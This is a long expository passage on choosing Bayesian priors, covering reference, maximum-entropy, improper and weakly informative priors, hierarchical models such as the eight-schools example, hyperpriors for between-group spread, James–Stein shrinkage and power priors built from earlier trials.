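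The coin in the earlier example came up tails five times and then heads, and q is its probability of tails. If the plan was to flip six times, the posterior is Beta(5.5, 1.5). If the plan was to stop at the first head, the expected number of flips is 1/(1 − q), so the prior becomes proportional to q^(−1/2) · (1 − q)^(−1) and the posterior is Beta(5.5, 1). The probability that the coin does not favour tails is 4.7% under the first plan and 2.2% under the second.

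This troubles Bayesians because it violates the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data about θ. The two plans give proportional likelihoods, so by this principle they provide the same evidence about θ. Bayesians who criticise p-values for depending on the experimenter's intentions can't easily defend a posterior that also depends on them.

Some statisticians, including George Box and George Tiao, accept this dependence on the stopping plan. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) quotes them as finding different answers "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) supports them by showing that credible intervals have better frequentist coverage when the prior matches the stopping plan, but that is a good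 argument only for people who want such coverage. James Berger, in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), calls such violations "the price that has to be paid for objectivity" and says they tend to be extremely minor. The effect is minor in the drug trial, where a plan to continue until 22 patients had failed to respond would move the posterior mean from 0.451 to 0.457, but with six coin flips the plan halves the probability.

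### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979, and Berger later helped develop them. The aim is to choose the prior from which the data can be expected to teach the most. The measure is the average, over possible parameter values and data, of the logarithm of the posterior density divided by the prior density:

∫∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) · ln[p(θ | y)/p(θ)] dy dθ

Maximising this for a single experiment usually gives an awkward prior that puts all its probability on a few separate points and changes with the sample size. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment indefinitely and used the prior that maximises the information in the limit.

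With one parameter, the reference prior is usually Jeffreys' prior, but the method also works in some cases where his rule doesn't apply. One example is measurements spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, for which the reference prior is proportional to 1/θ. If the largest of ten measurements is 8, the 95% credible interval runs from 8 to 8 × 0.05^(−1/10), or 10.8. Intervals built this way contain θ in exactly 95% of repetitions.

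With several parameters, the analyst has to name the one of interest, and the reference prior can change with that choice. In the table with 1,000 categories, the reference prior for the category with two observations gives it an estimated probability of 2.5/4, or 0.625, which is far better than 0.005. But an empty category gets 0.5/4, or 0.125, when it is the one of interest. Estimating all 1,000 categories separately in this way gives probabilities that add up to about 126 instead of 1. For such cases, Berger and colleagues recommend a compromise prior that adds only 1/1,000 of an observation to each category. The two occupied categories then get about 0.50 and 0.25.

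### Maximum entropy and transformation groups

The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted any two people with the same information to arrive at the same prior. One of his methods was to choose, among all distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is largest when the probabilities are equal, so the method spreads probability as evenly as the facts allow. If someone knows only that a die averages 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, each face gets 1.45 times the probability of the face before it, from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

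Maximum entropy suits problems where the available knowledge consists of averages, as is often the case in statistical physics. For continuous quantities, however, entropy depends on the scale. With no facts to fit, the method gives a flat prior on whichever scale the analyst uses, and a prior that is flat on p is not flat on p². Jaynes dealt with this by measuring entropy relative to a baseline distribution, but the analyst then needs another rule to choose the baseline.

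For this he used transformation groups, which are sets of changes that leave a problem essentially the same. For example, ignorance about the size σ of a measuring error should look the same in metres and in feet. Changing the units multiplies σ by a constant c, so the prior density f must satisfy f(σ) = c · f(cσ) for every c. Only f(σ) ∝ 1/σ satisfies this condition. If moving the zero point of a scale makes no difference, the prior for a location on that scale must be constant. Berger and colleagues report that, in problems with enough symmetry, such an argument can produce credible intervals with exact frequentist coverage.

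Many models have no such symmetry, and sometimes a symmetry conflicts with what people know. Gelman and colleagues point out that treating all shifts in the log-odds of a girl's birth as equivalent would make no sense. Jaynes's own symmetry argument for a probability of success led to the prior 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is flat on the log-odds scale.

### Improper priors

A constant density over the whole real line has infinite area, and so do 1/σ and 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Statisticians call such priors improper because they are not probability distributions. An analyst can still multiply one by the likelihood, and the result is a usable posterior if

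∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ < ∞

Berger and colleagues justify using an improper prior by cutting it off at wider and wider limits. Each truncated prior is proper, and if the integral of the likelihood times the improper prior is finite, the resulting posteriors approach the one from the improper prior.

If the integral of the prior times the likelihood is infinite, there is no posterior. Suppose the pump starts successfully in all 1,000 tests, and p is the probability that it fails to start. With Jaynes's prior, the product is p^(−1) · (1 − p)^999, whose integral is infinite near zero. Jeffreys' prior gives Beta(0.5, 1000.5), which is proper. According to Berger, Jeffreys' and reference priors nearly always lead to proper posteriors, for reasons that nobody understands well, while flat priors fairly often lead to improper ones.

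Replacing the improper prior with a proper one that resembles it doesn't help. With the same data, the pump's estimated failure probability is one in a million under Beta(0.001, 0.001) and one in ten million under Beta(0.0001, 0.0001), so the estimate depends on the arbitrary constant. Berger warns that a vague proper prior can hide such a problem without solving it, because the calculation appears to succeed. Similar failures are common with priors for the spread between groups.

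### Very wide priors

Many analysts try to be neutral by using a proper prior with a very large standard deviation. Suppose the trial's analyst gives the log-odds of response a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A response rate of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, less than half a standard deviation from the mean. The prior therefore puts about 65% of its probability on response rates below 1% or above 99%. Simulating trials from the prior would reveal the problem, since in about two-thirds of them either no patient would respond or all 40 would.

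For the observed result of 18 responses, this prior barely affects the estimate, because the data have about a thousand times its precision. For a pump with no failures in 1,000 tests, the prior largely determines the answer. The posterior median for the failure probability is about 6 in a million, compared with about 700 in a million under a flat prior on p. If the analyst raises the standard deviation to 100 in an attempt to be even more neutral, the median falls below 1 in 10³⁰, a level of confidence that a thousand tests cannot justify. As in the sex-ratio study, the wide prior gives most of its probability to values that nobody believes.

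### Weakly informative priors

An analyst can exclude such values with a weakly informative prior. A common recommendation for regression is to rescale each predictor to have a standard deviation of 1 and then give each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior assumes that most coefficients lie between −2 and 2. In a model of the log-odds of response, a coefficient of 2 for age means that a patient one standard deviation older has 7.4 times the odds of responding. If the average patient had a 35% chance of responding, the older patient would have an 80% chance. Few medical predictors have larger effects, so the prior excludes few realistic values. It also keeps the estimates finite when a predictor perfectly separates responders from non-responders.

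The recommendation is less safe in models with many predictors. Gelman and colleagues warn that checking each coefficient separately is not enough. With 100 coefficients, the prior implies that their squares add up to 100, give or take 14, so it practically rules out the possibility that only a handful of predictors matter. The earlier calculation showed that ten yes-or-no characteristics are enough to make extreme response rates common. Reducing each coefficient's prior standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32, would keep the combined effect of all ten at the size intended for one.

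For hierarchical models, Berger and colleagues also rescale the predictors, but they recommend giving the l coefficients a joint density proportional to (1 + Σβⱼ²)^(−(l−1)/2). Their reasoning is frequentist, in that they want the prior to be as spread out as possible without producing estimates that another method would improve on in mean squared error. This avoids deciding how large a realistic effect is, but loses the protection that such a decision offers when the data are weak.

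### Berger's case for conventional priors and Goldstein's reply

Berger and the statistician Michael Goldstein debated default priors in the journal *Bayesian Analysis* in 2006. Berger wants statisticians to agree on well-studied priors for standard problems and to call them objective, though he doesn't claim that any analysis is free of judgement. His main reason is that most people who analyse data are not statisticians and will never learn to turn their knowledge into a distribution.

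Berger gives the example of Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist who wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. This probability depends on the disease's prevalence and the test's positive rates among people with and without it, and Mossman had a sample for each. Berger suggested giving all three a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors and computing the probability for each set. Mossman set this up in a spreadsheet in a few hours. In one simulation with samples of 20, the 95% intervals missed the true value 4.7% of the time. Intervals from a standard log-odds method missed it only 0.2% of the time, so they were much too conservative.

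Experts' time is also scarce. Berger once worked on a fuel-economy model with about 3,000 parameters, for which engineers supplied priors where there were no data. The work was slow and expensive, and at first the engineers were so overconfident that their distributions hardly ever overlapped. Despite this effort, most of the parameters had default priors. Berger adds that subjective analysis is coherent only as an ideal. If an analyst spends three hours asking an expert about five parameters, the prior for any one of them will almost certainly differ from the prior the analyst would have reached by spending all three hours on it.

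In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), Goldstein accepts default priors as a convenience but objects to calling them objective, because users will take the word to mean that any reasonable person would have to accept the conclusion. He compares the label to a money-back guarantee that statisticians advertise to impress customers but do not intend to honor. He prefers the term "formal Bayes", which means only that the prior satisfies a formal rule.

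Goldstein's main example, from *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, compares two experiments. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry says he can predict coin flips by extrasensory perception. Each is right 9 times out of 10. The likelihoods are identical, so a default prior leads to the same conclusion about both, yet Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and not at all by Harry. He argues that a default analysis replaces the real question with an easier one, such as what a visitor from another planet might conclude.

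In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger replies that science benefits from keeping opinions about extrasensory perception separate from the evidence in the data, which a Bayes factor can summarise. If a person who isn't guessing could have any success rate from 0 to 1, nine successes are 9.3 times as probable as they would be under guessing. A reader who gave Joan even odds would then favour her by 9.3 to 1, while one who gave Harry a chance of one in a million would raise it to about one in 107,000. Berger concedes that the separation is incomplete, because the Bayes factor itself depends on a prior. If the success rate could only be above one half, the factor would be 18.5.

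Berger also complains about people who claim to be subjectivists but use "weakly informative" priors that specialists know to be terrible. He says, half in jest, that objective Bayesians are therefore the only true subjectivists. Mayo, in *Irony and Bad Faith*, asks what makes a prior terrible if it really reflects the analyst's beliefs. Berger's examples suggest that he judges priors by their performance, including how often the resulting intervals contain the true value, which is a largely frequentist standard. In a 2006 blog post about Berger's article, Gelman thought Berger favoured certain improper priors too much. Gelman preferred vague or weakly informative proper priors combined with checks of the model.

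The two sides differ most when the data are too weak to determine the conclusion. Goldstein would then report the range of conclusions that follow from reasonable priors, without giving any default special status. Berger thinks a good default deserves special status because it shows what someone with minimal prior information can learn from the data. In the 40-patient trial, the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior both give an estimate of 0.45, so it hardly matters which one represents minimal information. For the pump with two failures, they give 0.0030 and 0.0025, and an engineer who knew the failure records of similar pumps would have little reason to accept either.

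## Hierarchical priors: estimating the prior from related groups

The failure records of similar pumps show how much failure rates differ from pump to pump, and that variation can serve as a prior for the next pump's rate. A hierarchical prior treats related quantities, such as these failure rates, as draws from a common distribution, and the analyst estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with the quantities themselves. The centre and spread need their own prior, called a hyperprior.

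### Exchangeability and the normal model

Quantities θ₁, …, θ_J are exchangeable if their labels carry no information about their values, so that shuffling the labels would leave the analyst's joint distribution unchanged. An engineer who can't tell a set of pumps apart before testing them should treat their failure rates as exchangeable, even if he or she expects the rates to differ widely.

This judgement is the assumption beneath hierarchical models, as the lecture notes *Chapter 5 Hierarchical Model* point out. The connection comes from a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If the quantities belong to an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely, their joint distribution must have the form

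p(θ₁, …, θ_J) = ∫ p(θ₁ | φ) ⋯ p(θ_J | φ) p(φ) dφ

In other words, they behave like independent draws from one distribution whose parameters φ are unknown. The theorem doesn't give the shape of that distribution. Analysts usually assume that it is normal, which is a further judgement. The normal hierarchical model is then

y_j | θ_j ~ N(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j | μ, τ ~ N(μ, τ²)

where y_j is the estimate from group j, s_j is its standard error, and θ_j is the true value for that group. The common mean is μ, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values, or the spread between groups.

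If μ and τ were known, each group would have an ordinary normal prior, and the formula for combining a normal prior with an estimate would apply. Multiplying its top and bottom by τ²s_j² gives

posterior mean of θ_j = w_j·y_j + (1 − w_j)·μ, where w_j = τ²/(τ² + s_j²)

posterior variance of θ_j = w_j·s_j²

w_j is the weight given to the group's own estimate. If τ is zero, all groups have the same true value and w_j is zero. As τ grows, w_j approaches 1 and the groups affect one another less. For a given τ, estimates with larger standard errors shrink further towards μ.

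### The eight-schools example

The standard illustration comes from Rubin's (1981) *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*. Eight American schools ran separate randomised experiments on whether coaching raised scores on the SAT, a college admissions test marked from 200 to 800. The last two columns of the table apply the shrinkage formula with μ held at 8.

| School | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | Shrunken estimate if τ = 5 | Shrunken estimate if τ = 25 |
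|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 10.0 | 22.7 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.3 | 10.6 |

For school A, a τ of 5 gives a weight of 25/(25 + 225), or 0.1, so its estimate shrinks from 20 points above the mean to 2. With a τ of 25, the weight is 0.74. Shrinkage can also change the order of the schools. School C has the lowest raw estimate, but at τ = 5 school E has the lowest shrunken estimate, because its standard error is much smaller and its estimate therefore shrinks less.

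Using school A's estimate of 28 points alone ignores seven similar courses with smaller estimated effects. Averaging all eight schools, weighted by precision, gives 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1, but this assumes that the courses had exactly the same effect despite having different teachers and students. The data are consistent with that assumption, because the squared deviations from 7.7, each divided by its squared standard error, add up to 4.7, and chance alone would produce 7 on average. But a study this noisy could easily miss real differences of 5 or 10 points.

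Shrinkage also makes comparisons between groups more cautious. The raw difference between schools A and C is 31 points, or 1.4 standard errors. At τ = 5, the estimated difference shrinks to 3 points with a standard deviation of 6.7, or 0.4 standard deviations. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don’t have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend hierarchical models in place of the usual corrections for testing many hypotheses. Their example is a programme for premature babies at eight sites, where separate analyses found a significant effect at seven. After the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, only four remained significant. The correction widens every interval but leaves the estimates unchanged, whereas a hierarchical model moves the estimates towards one another.

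### Averaging over the spread

Since τ is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it from how far the schools' results scatter. Averaging over the true effects gives

y_j | μ, τ ~ N(μ, τ² + s_j²)

so the observed estimates should vary by more than their standard errors if τ is large. Multiplying these densities across schools and averaging over μ with a flat prior gives the probability of the data for each τ.

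| τ | Probability of the data relative to τ = 0 | Estimate for school A (μ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 14.2 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 22.7 |

With a flat prior on τ, the middle column is proportional to the posterior for τ. The median is about 5, and the chance that τ exceeds 20 is about 3%. The posterior for school A averages over the possible values of τ, and its mean is 11.4. On Gelman's blog, the physicist Phil Price (2014) puts the estimate at 10 points, with about half the probability between 7 and 16. The mean is higher than 10 because the small chance that the schools differ greatly gives the distribution a long upper tail.

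### Groups that are known to differ

A natural objection is that the analyst may know the groups to be different, in which case pooling them seems wrong. Exchangeability doesn't require the groups to be alike, though, and if they differ greatly then τ will be large and the estimates will hardly move. The objection has more force when the analyst knows *how* they differ. If school A had run a course twice as long as the others, its label would carry information, and shrinking it towards the common mean would throw that information away. (Noticing afterwards that school A has the largest estimate is not information of this kind, since some school had to.)

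The usual remedy is to put the known difference into the model:

θ_j | β₀, β₁, τ ~ N(β₀ + β₁x_j, τ²)

where x_j could be the length of the course. Each school then shrinks towards the prediction for a course of its length, and only the remaining differences need to be exchangeable.

Price similarly used a hierarchical model to estimate levels of indoor radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota counties. The counties with more than 100 measurements had average levels between 83 and 136 becquerels per cubic metre. Lac Qui Parle County had measurements from only two homes, which averaged 500. The model, which included a few explanatory variables, estimated the county's level at 192 ± 29. A reader of Price's post objected that this looks more reasonable than 500 only because the prior pulled it towards what people expected. A co-author replied that they had tested the model by predicting measurements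 they had held back. The reader pointed out that the test focused on counties with more than 50 measurements, so it is weaker evidence about counties with two.

### Priors for the spread between groups

The hyperprior on τ controls how much the estimates shrink. For years the common default was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) distribution for the variance τ², with a small ε such as 0.001. It was convenient because, given the θ_j, the posterior for τ² is also inverse-gamma. The manual for the popular program BUGS used it in its examples. Gelman (2006) showed in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that this prior can seriously distort the result.

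Converted to a density for τ, the prior is

p(τ) ∝ τ^(−2ε−1) · e^(−ε/τ²)

For small ε this is nearly proportional to 1/τ except very close to zero. With ε = 0.001, the density peaks at a τ of about 0.04 and is roughly 90 times as high at 0.1 as at 10. The data from the eight schools can't correct this, because their probability stays close to its maximum as τ falls to 0. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that τ is below 1 point is about 10%. It is about 50% if ε is 0.01, 60% if ε is 0.001 and 76% if ε is one in a million. Reducing ε, which is meant to make the prior vaguer, therefore moves the posterior towards τ = 0, where the schools' effects are identical, and in the limit the posterior is improper.

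Statisticians describe this prior in ways that seem to conflict. Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, warns that such priors heavily favour tiny variances, while Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, cite a proof that most of the probability lies away from zero. Each description is correct for part of the distribution. With ε = 0.001, the prior puts 79% of its probability on values of τ above 10⁵⁰. Any data rule out those values, and the steep slope near zero then determines how the prior weights the remaining ones.

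A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. Inverse-gamma(1, 1) puts 94% of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5, whatever the units. That range is too low for test scores, because the prior nearly rules out differences of 10 points, and far too high for effects measured in log-odds, because τ has only a 2% chance of being below 0.5.

Gelman recommended working directly with τ, which is in the same units as the effects, and started with a flat prior on it. For large τ, each group contributes a factor of 1/τ to the probability of the data, and averaging over μ cancels one of them, so with J groups the posterior tail falls off as 1/τ^(J−1). The area under this tail is finite only with three or more groups, and with exactly three the tail is still very long. For schools A, B and C alone, a flat prior leaves a 14% chance that τ exceeds 100 points, which Gelman considered about the largest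 realistic value for all such courses.

For small numbers of groups he proposed the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-like curve with very heavy tails:

p(τ) ∝ 1/(1 + τ²/A²)

Gelman set the half-Cauchy's scale A to 25, a little above the spread he expected. With the three schools, this reduces the chance of a τ above 100 to about 0.5%. The half-normal distribution, p(τ) ∝ e^(−τ²/2φ²), is stricter, with 95% of its probability below 1.96φ, compared with 12.7A for the half-Cauchy. Gelman later favoured the half-normal. In *3 new priors you can’t do without, for coefficients and variance parameters*, he suggests rescaling the data so that a difference of 1 is large and then using a half-normal with scale 1. He adds that the flat priors he once used lead analysts to overestimate the spread.

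An analyst can choose the scale by working out what a given τ would mean for the effects. *Fluoride Varnish in a Changing Preventive Environment* (2025) does this for dental trials that compare tooth decay in treated and untreated children as a ratio, analysed as a logarithm. About 95% of true effects lie within 1.96τ of the mean. A τ of 0.25 therefore puts about 95% of the trials' true ratios within a factor of e^0.49, or 1.6, of the typical ratio, while a τ of 1 widens that factor to 7. The analysis used a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which gives a τ above 1 a probability of under 5%.

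These alternatives mostly do better in simulations, though not on every measure. Brehm and colleagues generated 100 data sets for each setting, using designs that resembled the eight schools and two other designs, and compared inverse-gamma priors with matched priors from the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy. The half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of τ, but they caused more computational problems when τ was very small. Intervals from the inverse-gamma priors were shorter and contained the true value about as often.

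Liu defends the inverse-gamma family if the analyst centres it on a plausible variance. An inverse-gamma(a, b) prior peaks at b/(a + 1), so an analyst who expects a variance of m can choose a to reflect confidence in that guess and set b to m(a + 1). In simulations with 10, 30 or 100 groups, Liu reports that these priors gave more accurate variance estimates than vague ones. The simulations are weak support for the method, though, because Liu centred the priors on the true variance, which no analyst would know. Inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) also did almost as well on bias and error rates. Liu attributes this to a sharp peak near a variance of 1, but that can't be right, because Liu's own formula puts the peak at 0.0099.

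### Penalised complexity priors

*Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) derives a prior for τ from four principles. It starts from the simplest model, called the base model, in which τ is zero and the groups don't differ. The first principle is that the prior should favour the base model until the data support a more complex one, so the prior's density should be highest at τ = 0 and fall as τ increases. Inverse-gamma priors violate this principle because their density at zero is always zero.

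The next principle sets the measure of complexity. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD), the information lost by using one distribution in place of another. Let a normal distribution with a tiny standard deviation σ₀ stand in for the base model. The divergence from it of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ is

KLD = ½ · [τ²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(τ²/σ₀²)]

When σ₀ is tiny, the first term dominates. Simpson and colleagues define distance from the base model as d = √(2·KLD), which is then approximately τ/σ₀ and so proportional to τ.

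They also require the penalty to grow at a constant rate, so that each extra unit of distance reduces the density by the same factor. Only an exponential distribution has this property:

p(τ) = λe^(−λτ)

Finally, the user sets the scale by naming a value U that τ is unlikely to exceed and the probability a that it does. For an exponential distribution, P(τ > U) = e^(−λU). Setting this equal to a gives

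λ = −ln(a)/U

For the schools, a τ of 30 would mean that the effects of the middle 95% of courses span almost 120 points, which is hard to believe of short-term coaching. If an analyst gives τ a 5% chance of exceeding 30, λ is 2.996/30, or about 0.10. This prior has a mean of 10 points and a median of 6.9. Averaged over τ, a school's deviation from the mean has a standard deviation of √2/λ, or about 14 points. With a = 0.01, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.31U, which is Simpson and colleagues' rule of thumb.

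Researchers now use the method in many fields. *makemyprior* (Hem, Fuglstad and Riebler, 2021) gives a genetic example in which a variance above 4 is unlikely, so it sets P(standard deviation > 2) = 0.05, which makes λ about 1.5. *STAMP* (Yamada and Fujii, 2026) uses U = 1.5 and a = 0.05 for differences between Japanese basketball teams in log shot frequency from each part of the court. Yamada and Fujii simulated shot charts from the prior at several scales and kept only the scales that produced realistic charts.

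Choosing U takes more care when the groups are linked. Models of disease rates often let each district resemble its neighbours, and the spread parameter then describes how a district differs from its neighbours instead of from the overall mean. In *An intuitive Bayesian spatial model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling*, Riebler, Sørbye and colleagues (2016) calculated the typical variance of a district's effect when this parameter equals 1. It was 0.29 for Mittelfranken and 0.40 for Arnsberg, two German regions with 12 districts each, and 4.78 for the 3,111 counties of the continental United States. The same prior would therefore allow standard deviations about four times as large in the United States as in Mittelfranken. Riebler and colleagues rescale the model so that U has the same meaning on every map.

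Simpson and colleagues show that separate priors with exponential tails on each effect can't allow for both a few large effects and hundreds close to zero. They recommend a prior with a heavier tail in this case, such as the half-Cauchy. They also found that half-normal priors performed badly when the true spread was moderately large, which is a reason to err on the large side when choosing a half-normal's scale.

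### Whether hyperpriors only move the problem up a level

A critic can say that the analyst has only replaced an arbitrary prior on the effects with an arbitrary prior on τ. The eight schools example shows how much the prior on τ matters.

| Prior on τ | Chance that τ is below 1 point | Posterior mean for school A |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% | 11.4 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 11% | 11.0 |
| Half-normal, scale 15 | 12% | 10.7 |
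| Penalised complexity, P(τ > 30) = 0.05 | 17% | 9.9 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 38% | 8.0 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 60% | 8.5 |

An analyst who fixed τ in advance could get an estimate for school A anywhere from 8 to 28, depending on the value chosen. The first four priors in the table differ a good deal in shape, yet their estimates lie within 1.5 points of one another, because all eight schools provide evidence about τ. Here, putting a prior on τ instead of fixing it makes the estimate much less sensitive to the analyst's choice. But the inverse-gamma rows show that a bad hyperprior can still add a strong assumption the analyst never intended.

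The analyst can also add another level when there are data to inform it. Gelman analysed an agricultural experiment with nine sources of variation, each with its own τ. He gave all nine a half-Cauchy prior with a common unknown scale and estimated that scale as 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.1. The intervals for the individual τs became much narrower. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collections of past trials. Each collection has its own τ, drawn from a half-normal distribution whose scale is estimated from all the collections together, and the result serves as a prior for τ in the next collection. The analyst still has to choose a prior for the top level, but it usually has little influence on the effects at the bottom.

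### Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein result

Empirical Bayes avoids a hyperprior. The analyst finds the values of μ and τ that make the data most probable, treats them as known and applies the shrinkage formula. The lecture notes *Chapter 6 Hierarchical models* describe this as a convenient approximation to the full hierarchy that understates the uncertainty because it ignores possible error in the estimates of μ and τ.

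In the eight schools example, the error is large. The most probable value of τ is exactly zero, so empirical Bayes gives every school the pooled estimate of 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 16. Under the full hierarchy, school A has roughly a one-in-four chance of an effect above 16. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) notes that estimates of τ often collapse to zero when there are few studies, and that a proper prior on τ prevents this. With hundreds of groups, τ is known precisely and the two methods give nearly the same results.

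The best-known argument for shrinkage needs no prior at all. Suppose there are J independent estimates y_j, each with the same standard error s. The obvious estimate of each θ_j is y_j, and the expected total of the squared errors is Js². In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, with three or more groups, the following estimate has a smaller expected total whatever the true values are:

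θ̂_j = (1 − (J − 2)s²/Σy_i²) · y_j

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later explained the James–Stein estimator as empirical Bayes. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², the ideal estimate multiplies y_j by 1 − s²/(s² + τ²). The sum Σy_i² is then (s² + τ²) times a chi-squared variable with J degrees of freedom, and the mean of that variable's reciprocal is 1/(J − 2). So (J − 2)s²/Σy_i² is an unbiased estimate of s²/(s² + τ²), the unknown part of the formula. An analyst who also estimates the centre from the data replaces J − 2 with J − 3 and needs at least four groups.

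The gain is largest when the true values are close to the centre. If all of them are zero, the expected total squared error falls from Js² to 2s². If they are far from it, Σy_i² is large and the estimates barely move. The guarantee doesn't depend on exchangeability, so it gives even people who reject priors a strong reason to accept partial pooling.

This result covers only the total squared error. Suppose s is 1 and there are ten groups, nine with a true value of 0 and one with a true value of 5. The expected total falls from 10 to about 8. The expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.6 for each of the nine ordinary groups, but rises from 1 to about 2.7 for the unusual group. A school district choosing among many courses might accept that trade-off, but the head of the one school with an excellent course would not, and could reasonably ask for a model that includes whatever makes the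 course different.

A full hierarchy can do about as well by this standard. Simpson and colleagues calculated the expected total for seven groups with a standard error of 1. The penalised complexity prior performed almost identically to a half-Cauchy prior when it was set to give a 1% chance that τ exceeds 5. When it was set to give a 1% chance that τ exceeds 1, it did worse than no shrinkage if the true values were far from zero, because it had given such values almost no probability.

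### How many groups are enough

Even if every group's true value were known exactly, an estimate of τ from J groups would have a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(J − 1)). That is 35% for five groups, 27% for eight, 13% for thirty and 7% for a hundred. Errors in the groups' estimates increase it further, which is why data from eight schools with standard errors of 9 to 18 points can't distinguish a τ of 0 from a τ of 5.

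Gelman expected a flat prior on τ to work well with about five groups or more. With fewer, the result depends heavily on the prior. Liu cites simulations in which estimates of τ without a prior were unreliable with fewer than roughly 30 groups. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) has at least 100 sites, enough to estimate τ well, so it uses half-normal priors mainly to make the computation more stable. With between five and 30 groups, an analyst should try several reasonable priors, as in the table for school A.

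*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) suggests a somewhat more informative prior for clinical trials, because the few patient subgroups in a typical trial usually won't determine τ. One option is a half-normal whose scale is the treatment effect that the trial's planners hoped to detect. Under this prior, the treatment effects in two subgroups have a 90% chance of differing by between 0.02 and 3.09 times the hoped-for effect.

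The 40-patient trial has the same difficulty if the patients came from four clinics. Suppose that 7 of the 10 patients at one clinic responded, while the rate across all clinics was 0.45. On the log-odds scale, the clinic's estimate has a standard error of 0.69. Its shrunken response rate is 0.46 if τ is 0.1 and 0.62 if τ is 1. The correlation of 0.05 between patients at the same clinic, considered earlier, corresponds to a τ of about 0.45 and gives a rate of 0.53. Four clinics provide almost no evidence for choosing among these values of τ, so the choice has to come from records of earlier trials or from someone who knows the clinics.

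## Building a prior from earlier studies

Earlier trials can supply a whole prior, not just a value of τ. The prior Beta(7.6, 14.1) for the 40-patient trial would be easy to defend if about 35% of similar patients had responded to the drug in earlier trials. To build such a prior, an analyst searches for earlier studies, judges their relevance and combines them. The analyst then discounts the result, because the new trial may differ from all the old ones, and measures how much the prior contributes.

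### Finding and judging the studies

Analysts should decide how to search for and select studies before looking at results, because the choice of studies can determine the conclusion. Suppose three earlier trials of the drug had 6 responders among 30 patients, 10 among 35 and 14 among 35, for a total of 30 among 100. If the analyst adds all 100 patients and the new trial's 18 responders among 40 to a flat prior, the posterior mean is 0.35, and the probability that the response rate exceeds the standard treatment's 0.30 is 87%. An analyst who found reasons to drop the two less successful trials would get a mean of 0.43 and a probability of 99%.

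In its draft guidance of January 2026, the FDA asks drug companies to list in advance their criteria for including studies, to describe every source they left out and why, and to look for evidence that counts against the drug. It also says a company can sometimes decide how to borrow from a trial while still blinded to that trial's results. This is good protection against choosing a method to suit the results, but it is impossible once the results are public.

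An earlier study's relevance depends on whether its patients, treatments and outcome measures were similar, and on whether medical care has changed since. The FDA prefers borrowing from randomised comparisons, which rests on fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing from a single group of patients. If a new trial recruits sicker patients, the response rate may fall in both the treated and control groups while the difference between them stays much the same. The 40-patient example borrows a response rate rather than a difference between groups, so it is harder to justify. Records on individual patients help because the analyst can adjust for known differences. In one proposed trial for children with multiple sclerosis, the company modelled how relapse rates change with age to make better use of data from adults.

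### Power priors

The simplest way to discount a study is to count each of its patients as a fraction of a patient. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described this method, the power prior, in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the historical data y₀ to a power δ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | y₀, δ) ∝ p(y₀ | θ)^δ · p₀(θ)

where p₀ is the prior from before the historical data. With 30 responders among 100 patients and a Beta(1, 1) starting prior, the power prior is Beta(1 + 30δ, 1 + 70δ). The new trial then gives a Beta(19 + 30δ, 23 + 70δ) posterior.

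| Discount factor δ | Historical patients counted | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 94% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.42 | 87% |

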